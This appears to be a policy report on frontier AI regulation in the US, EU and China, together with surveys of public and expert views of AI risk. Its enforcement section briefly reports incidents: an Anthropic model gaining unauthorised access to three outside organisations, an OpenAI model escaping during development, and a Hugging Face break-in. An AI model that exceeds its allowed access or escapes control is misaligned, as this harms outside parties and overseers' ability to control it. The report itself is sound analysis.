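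| China, binding rules | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could influence public opinion; label AI-generated content | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | August 2023; labelling rules September 2025 |
| China, standards and guidance | The same developers | Recommended tests of training data and answers; guidance on severe risks | None directly | Several dates; latest framework 2026 |

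The three American laws are similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls them a de facto national standard. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. But the thresholds leave gaps. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the most significant duties in Illinois fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could train a very capable model and avoid most of them. A developer that finds a way to train with fewer computing operations could also stay below the threshold for operations, however capable its model is.

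Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring audits. A developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether the company followed its own standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made specific promises, so the law might discourage them.

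Lobbying caused some of the gaps. The same NYU article reports that New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies' lobbying weakened SB 53 as well. In Illinois, however, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI joined the industry campaign against the bill.

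The laws have already affected what companies write. California requires a large developer that significantly changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats this requirement almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though more capable models might have prompted some of those revisions anyway. The legal duty is also limited, because a developer must explain why it changed its framework but doesn't have to list every promise it altered.

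### Who signed the European code

Signing the code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way. When the Commission confirmed the code in August 2025, signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

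The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral from the safety index, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

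Meta openly refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The American government also criticized the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

Signing the code is a poor guide to how careful a company is. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the July index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see, since the code requires companies to inform the regulator. Its models may also fall outside the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. In either case, European law had not produced the kind of public evidence used in the index.

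### How large the fines are

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but it is trivial for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million about every 90 seconds. An EU fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $10.5 billion.

In the game, that difference affects whether a fine deters a developer. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion gains $50 million by skipping tests that the law requires (both figures are invented). California's maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, a fiftieth of that gain, even if the developer were certain to pay it. The state would have to prove more than fifty violations to make skipping the tests unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million, so it would deter the developer if the chance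 of paying it were above one in six.

Developers that break these laws risk more than fines. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a large developer more than any fine. In California, employees who report wrongdoing can sue a company that retaliates against them. A proven violation would also embarrass a developer that presents itself as careful.

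### Enforcement so far

The EU's enforcement powers are only four months old. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, including for refusing to answer a request. Before then it depended largely on companies' goodwill, and the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

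The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly among the recipients. Their cases concern the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office considered inadequate. In November the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what they had changed since, Uuk reports. Public reports up to early December mention requests for information but no fines.

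These cases may also show the Act's limits. Lawyers told Constantin that its research exemption puts testing beyond the regulator's authority. If they are right, a model that escapes during development, as OpenAI's did, could do serious damage without its developer breaking the Act's safety rules. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, also complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

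Checking developers' claims takes staff as well as legal powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the EU's new enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Enforcement could also lead to a trade dispute, because President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

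California has moved faster, though mostly with older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A state can bring claims like these against any kind of company, and no court has ruled on them yet.

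SB 53, California's first frontier AI law, did not cover the break-in, which prompted investigations in both Sacramento and Brussels. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and there are no reports that the break-in hurt anyone. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake.

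### Can Washington override the states?

The federal government has tried for a year to weaken state AI laws, but none of its main attempts had become a statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In a December 2025 order, President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can override a state law.

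A legal challenge can push a state to change a law even without a court victory. xAI and the Justice Department went to court over a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The original law did not address frontier risks, but the case shows how a state might retreat from an expensive dispute.

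State AI laws stand for now, but Congress could override them. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, one of its two sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, wanted stricter state laws to survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a complete override less likely.

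### China's rules

China mainly regulates AI services that are offered to the public. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have made providers responsible for what their services produce. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover most internal deployment.

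In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published guidance on how to do the assessment, and this later became the basis of a national standard. Under the guidance, a provider should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is officially voluntary, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to persuade regulators to register its service.

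Most of the 31 risks are about politically forbidden content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights, and very little of the list is about weapons or loss of control. This may help explain why models from Alibaba and Z.ai did well on some public tests of refusals while their developers published almost nothing about biological weapons. A developer that prepares carefully for Chinese registration gets a lot of practice at making its model refuse forbidden questions, but has much less reason to test whether the model could guide someone through making a virus.

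TC260's newer AI safety governance frameworks cover more severe dangers, including loss of control, but they are guidance. A Chinese developer that wants customers in Europe also has to follow the AI Act, whether or not it signed the code.

### The case for letting developers differ

Not all of these differences are a problem. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), argues that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is an attempt at a compromise. Developers design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and publish the evidence behind them so that the government can check it. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives incident reports, so they are well informed but have an interest in how the system develops.

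The history of cyber testing supports their argument. A law written in 2024 might well have required every developer to keep using hacking puzzles that have since become too easy for the best models.

Different methods can also catch different mistakes. Suppose three models share a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 30% chance of missing it. If all three developers use the same test, a design flaw that makes it miss the ability in one model will make it miss the ability in all three. If they use three unrelated tests, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But a developer whose test misses the ability benefits only if another developer finds it and tells them.

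Models also need different tests because they pose different risks. A developer of an image generator has to check whether it will undress real people in photographs, but a model that only writes code doesn't need that test. A developer of an open-weight model should test how it behaves after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests. A single checklist would waste some developers' time and miss other developers' biggest problems. Its fixed cost could also keep a small company out of the market, even if Google would barely notice it.

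This is a good argument for letting developers choose how they test for a danger such as help with biological weapons, but a much weaker one for letting the developer of a highly capable general-purpose model decide whether to test for it at all. Mistral and DeepSeek published no such tests for the flagship models in the July index, so other developers had no results from either company to learn from.

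## What does the public know about AI risk and AI developers?

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, about half are more concerned than excited about it, and large majorities want independent safety tests before powerful models are released. Far fewer people know much about AI. In one survey, only 28% could pick out the correct description of what a chatbot does when it answers a question. In another, more than half said they weren't familiar enough with a dispute over a model's safety to take a side. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1% mention technology.

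### Hearing, understanding, worrying and ranking

A person can hear about a danger without understanding it, or worry about it but care more about other problems. Surveys measure awareness, understanding, worry and priority with different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much people had heard about AI, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers worry. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, tested understanding in a survey, which Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses. Gallup (2026) uses an open question to measure how people rank problems, and its *Most Important Problem* gives monthly results up to September 2026.

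| What it measures | Question | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" | Pew, 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 48% a lot, 48% a little |
| Understanding | What is a chatbot doing when it responds? (four options) | Searchlight, 2,301 adults, August 2025 | 28% correct |
| Worry | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? | Pew, 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 52% more concerned |
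| Ranking | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Gallup, 2026 | About 1% technology |

None of these questions is about severe risk. The worry question is about daily life, so someone who fears an engineered virus and someone annoyed by customer-service bots would give the same answer. The ranking question probably misses some concern about AI, because a person who expects to lose a job to it may answer "unemployment". But even if the true share were several times the 1% who named AI, it would be far below the 26% who named government and the 17% who named the cost of living.

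### Trends in concern

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The overall share has barely changed since then, but concern rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%.

Whether public concern about AI appears to be rising depends on the question asked and the years compared. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% in 2023. Just over half said it does equal amounts of harm and good.

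Young adults are the most negative about AI's effect on society, but they worry less than older adults about catastrophe. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll of 1,690 adults, 34% of those aged 18 to 29 were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, compared with 56% of those 65 or older. The gap was about as large for biological and chemical weapons. So a rise in young people's general concern about AI doesn't show that they have become more worried about the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

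Americans also seem unusually worried about AI. Concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026). Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name the most important problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, as Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports.

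### Dangers people name for themselves

People say they worry about AI dangers that a pollster lists, but they name very few of those dangers unprompted. In 2025, 57% of Americans told Pew that AI's risks to society were high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, gave the results in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The first column below shows those results converted to shares of all adults, and the second shows Verasight's results from June 2026.

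| Danger | Named without prompting | When asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | About 15% | 73% agree that AI threatens human connection |
| Inaccurate information | About 10% | 67% feel some or a great deal of anxiety |
| Loss of control over AI | About 10% | 85% very or somewhat concerned |
| Deliberate misuse | About 6% | 87% concerned about biological or chemical weapons, 90% about cyberattacks |
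| Job loss | About 5% | 87% very or somewhat concerned |

The unprompted figures are minimums, since Pew did not ask this question of people who rated the risks lower, but the gap is still very large. Concern also varied little across most of the dangers on Verasight's list. Between 43% and 51% of respondents were "very concerned" about each of five dangers, from job loss to cyberattacks, and only falling behind China worried far fewer people. Respondents could choose only "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, so people who had never thought about a danger had no way to say so.

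Some of the public's fear of AI comes from films. Yam noticed that many people mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out decades before today's chatbots. The films give people a vivid idea of an AI escaping control without showing what a company might do to prevent it.

### What people understand

In the Gallup survey on harm and good, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June, put the figure at 68%, up from 60% a year earlier.

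People's knowledge of AI looks weaker when they are quizzed on it. In the Searchlight survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of existing text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for them to follow. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% correctly said it predicts the next words, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Many chatbots now also search the web, which makes the database answer a more understandable mistake.

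This misunderstanding matters for safety. A database contains only what somebody put into it, so people who think of a model as a database may not see why its developer has to test it to find out what it can do, or why it might answer a dangerous question that nobody prepared it to answer.

A smaller YouGov (2026) quiz of 1,000 Americans in April found that 34% knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", including 41% of daily AI users. Knowing an abbreviation is a poor test of understanding, though, because a person who doesn't know it could still have sensible views about risk.

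Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure. For the most capable models, however, the evidence suggests that the United States is ahead. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tests. Pew asked about AI in general, though, so some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories.

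Verasight asked whether people would support making companies publish their safety test results, but not whether they knew that California already requires large developers to report on each new model. Someone who supports such a rule could want a stricter law or could think there is none.

### Can people tell a careful developer from a careless one?

Many people haven't heard of the companies they would need to compare. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March for *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* and found that 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of DeepSeek and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers invented, so few people were ticking names at random. Products are sometimes better known than their makers. In Verasight's June survey, 51% had heard of Grok, which xAI makes.

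People who know the companies have opinions about them, but mostly not about their safety tests. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a reputation ranking of 100 companies (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic also ranks above OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, but that may be a coincidence. The Harris Poll (2026), which produced the reputation ranking, asked people to rate only companies they said they were familiar with, on six dimensions of reputation. Politics also affects the scores. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher (Axios, 2026).

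The order reverses on measures of how much people like the products. YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans* reports general likability scores of 22.4 for ChatGPT and 15.2 for Claude among people who know each brand.

People tend to mention the military when they explain their views of Anthropic. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, several people praised the company for its stance on military and surveillance uses, while xAI and the data company Palantir drew the most negative comments. But the question on AI in war in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) opened with a statement that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some people may therefore have been praising Anthropic for a refusal they had just read about.

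Verasight asked people about the suspension of Fable 5 on 18 and 19 June, a week after the US government's order had led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The survey asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. This suggests that most people could not have ranked developers by how carefully they test. If so, a developer that tests carefully gains little with the general public, even if its business customers might value it.

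### Does information change people's views?

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

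Survey respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
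| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median exaggerates the effect because it could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers changed their answers most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

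This audience was more concerned about AI risk than the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters that used the same sentence, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to skip it, the average shift is too high. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. There was no control group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted.

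A randomised experiment solves some of these problems by giving similar groups different information and comparing their answers. Verasight ran a small one on a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. About half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. With about 840 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size. The experiment also tested the effect of a politician's name, not the effect of learning about AI.

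Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of the same 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. Their views of AI's likely impact on the country were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds (1 would be a perfect match), so people were not just making up an answer on the day. In those months Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and the government forced Fable offline, yet the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

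### Support for testing, and distrust of everyone involved

In that second round, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Support for compulsory testing is just as broad. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system it found to pose a risk.

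Advocacy groups that campaign for stricter AI rules get results similar to those of pollsters who don't. A poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that presented arguments for and against regulation. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

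*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies.

They may prefer independent experts partly because they distrust both the companies and the government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing and using it responsibly. In a survey by Anthropic, itself an AI company, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

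Distrust of the government partly depends on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, lack of confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Distrust also varies with the question's wording. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, which asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, only 47% of respondents had little or none.

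### Why support may not become pressure

In these polls, about 89% of people want independent testing, but only about 1% name technology as the country's biggest problem. A lawmaker who votes against a testing bill will therefore lose few votes over it, while the companies affected will notice. Industry lobbying helped remove the audit requirement from New York's law under these conditions.

Some of the support is also shallow. Two-thirds of Verasight's respondents backed the plan to take half of AI companies' stock, a far more drastic step than testing, which suggests that many people will approve almost any proposal to restrain the industry. Verasight offered no "not sure" option when it asked about blocking dangerous systems. When it offered one in a question about who should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose it, while 49% chose the government and 15% the companies.

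General support for regulation doesn't settle the details that lawmakers disagree on, such as who tests models and what happens when one fails. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation and 15% the states, but a third weren't sure. Companies can also present a weak bill as the regulation people asked for. Voters may be suspicious of that, since 43% told Verasight that the industry's proposals are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% that they are mainly designed to protect the public.

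Opposition to data centres shows how quickly a quiet preference can strengthen. In the four months between Annenberg's two survey rounds, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Unlike a missing test for biological weapons, a data centre has an address and a planning hearing, and neighbours can see who is responsible for it.

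AI safety laws can pass without much public pressure, as they did in California, New York and Illinois. When few voters follow the issue, a lawmaker who wants safety rules can point to polls showing that hardly anyone objects. A serious accident could push AI up the public's list of national problems within weeks, and people's views would then depend heavily on whom they blamed.

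## Is the public more worried than the experts?

Americans are much more worried than AI researchers about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. The two groups are similarly worried about false information and weak regulation. Some kinds of experts are more worried than the public about catastrophe, but it is doubtful that others are. In a 2026 forecasting survey, experts thought a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050 was considerably more likely than the public did.

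### The same questions for both groups

The best-known comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The adults, surveyed in August 2024, belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population.

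Because no comparable list of AI experts exists, Pew's researchers compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then invited those who lived in the United States. Respondents took part between August and October 2024 and had to confirm that they worked on AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so "expert" is a broad term here. Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and they represent only the people who replied.

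| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
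| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more that government regulation will be too weak than too strong | About 60% | 56% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but they did not dismiss specific problems. They were also more pessimistic about one job, truck driving, with 62% expecting fewer truck drivers compared with 33% of the public. This is probably because experts have more confidence in AI's driving. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers.

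The experts also disagreed among themselves. Men were more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% versus 36%). Experts at universities were more likely than those at companies to have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (60% versus 39%).

The specific concerns in the published comparison did not include weapons or loss of control, so these surveys reveal little about views on catastrophic risk. The experts' answers are also more than two years old. They are still widely used, and according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index relied on them. The public's overall concern has barely changed since 2024, but experts' views may have shifted after two years of rapid progress.

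### Forecasts of severe harm

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

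In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

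Pew found the public more concerned about AI than experts were, but the public gave lower odds of a disaster. One possible reason is that the public expects AI to be less important. In April and May the institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had also answered in 2025, experts averaged 8.06 and the public 7.25. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as credit cards can dislike it without expecting it to cause deaths.

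The same survey also shows how much the sample matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, close to Pew's 56%. But 42% of the public also expected a positive effect, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The institute's public panel consists largely of people who took an active part in its earlier research. Weighting can correct for their age or education, but not for the absence of people who would never join a forecasting panel. Differences in the answer options may also explain some of the gap.

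The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts gave one answer assuming slow progress, with AI a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI able by then to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives their median answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
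|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from faster progress. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The time horizon matters about as much as the speed of progress. An expert who expects rapid progress could put the risk at 1% for 2030 and 10% for 2100.

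Nobody can check these numbers for decades, and experts have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from, so a median of 0.08% is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies.

### What specialists think of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming figures. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided their probabilities for the next five years among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

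They did this first for a scenario where governments and companies take no further measures against AI risk, then for one where both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, no further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
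| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warn against inferring one. The risks overlap heavily, since one AI-designed virus could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be calculated as if they were independent. That calculation would give about 85% for 18 risks of exactly 10% each.

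The definition of catastrophe explains part of the alarm. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage of similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one death with $100,000. A cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anybody, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

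The Delphi experts still look more pessimistic than the forecasting panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. That figure covers every kind of AI-driven event, including those with as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. The comparison is rough because the Delphi figure is a mean and also covers intangible harm.

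Who took part may also matter. People willing to complete three rounds of questions about AI risk are probably more interested in the subject, and more worried about it, than the average conference author. Many of them are also co-authors of the paper. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though according to the paper the bank did not influence the results. The phrase "pragmatic measures" is another weakness, because each expert had to imagine what it covered.

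When all the experts could pick three top concerns from the full list, their choices varied widely. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity, so even experts do not worry about risks strictly in order of how much damage they expect. They agreed much more about who was responsible and who was most exposed. They placed most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and considered users and the wider public the most exposed.

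### What people inside an AI company expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

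The two samples were very different. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the research. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed them and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, education and income. The 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll covering every department, so they included lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers.

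Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. If 20% gave that answer to the Nobel question, the 39% who said yes would be about 31% of all adults. Staff couldn't answer "don't know", though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%, while most of the other answers changed less.

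These expectations are about AI's ability, and people who share them may be hopeful or worried. But in both groups surveyed, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff therefore don't appear to be more optimistic about how a given level of AI ability would affect jobs. They mainly differ in expecting AI to become more capable, which should make them expect more disruption. Pew's experts were much less worried about jobs, with only 39% expecting fewer of them, but they answered two years earlier and most probably did not work at a leading developer.

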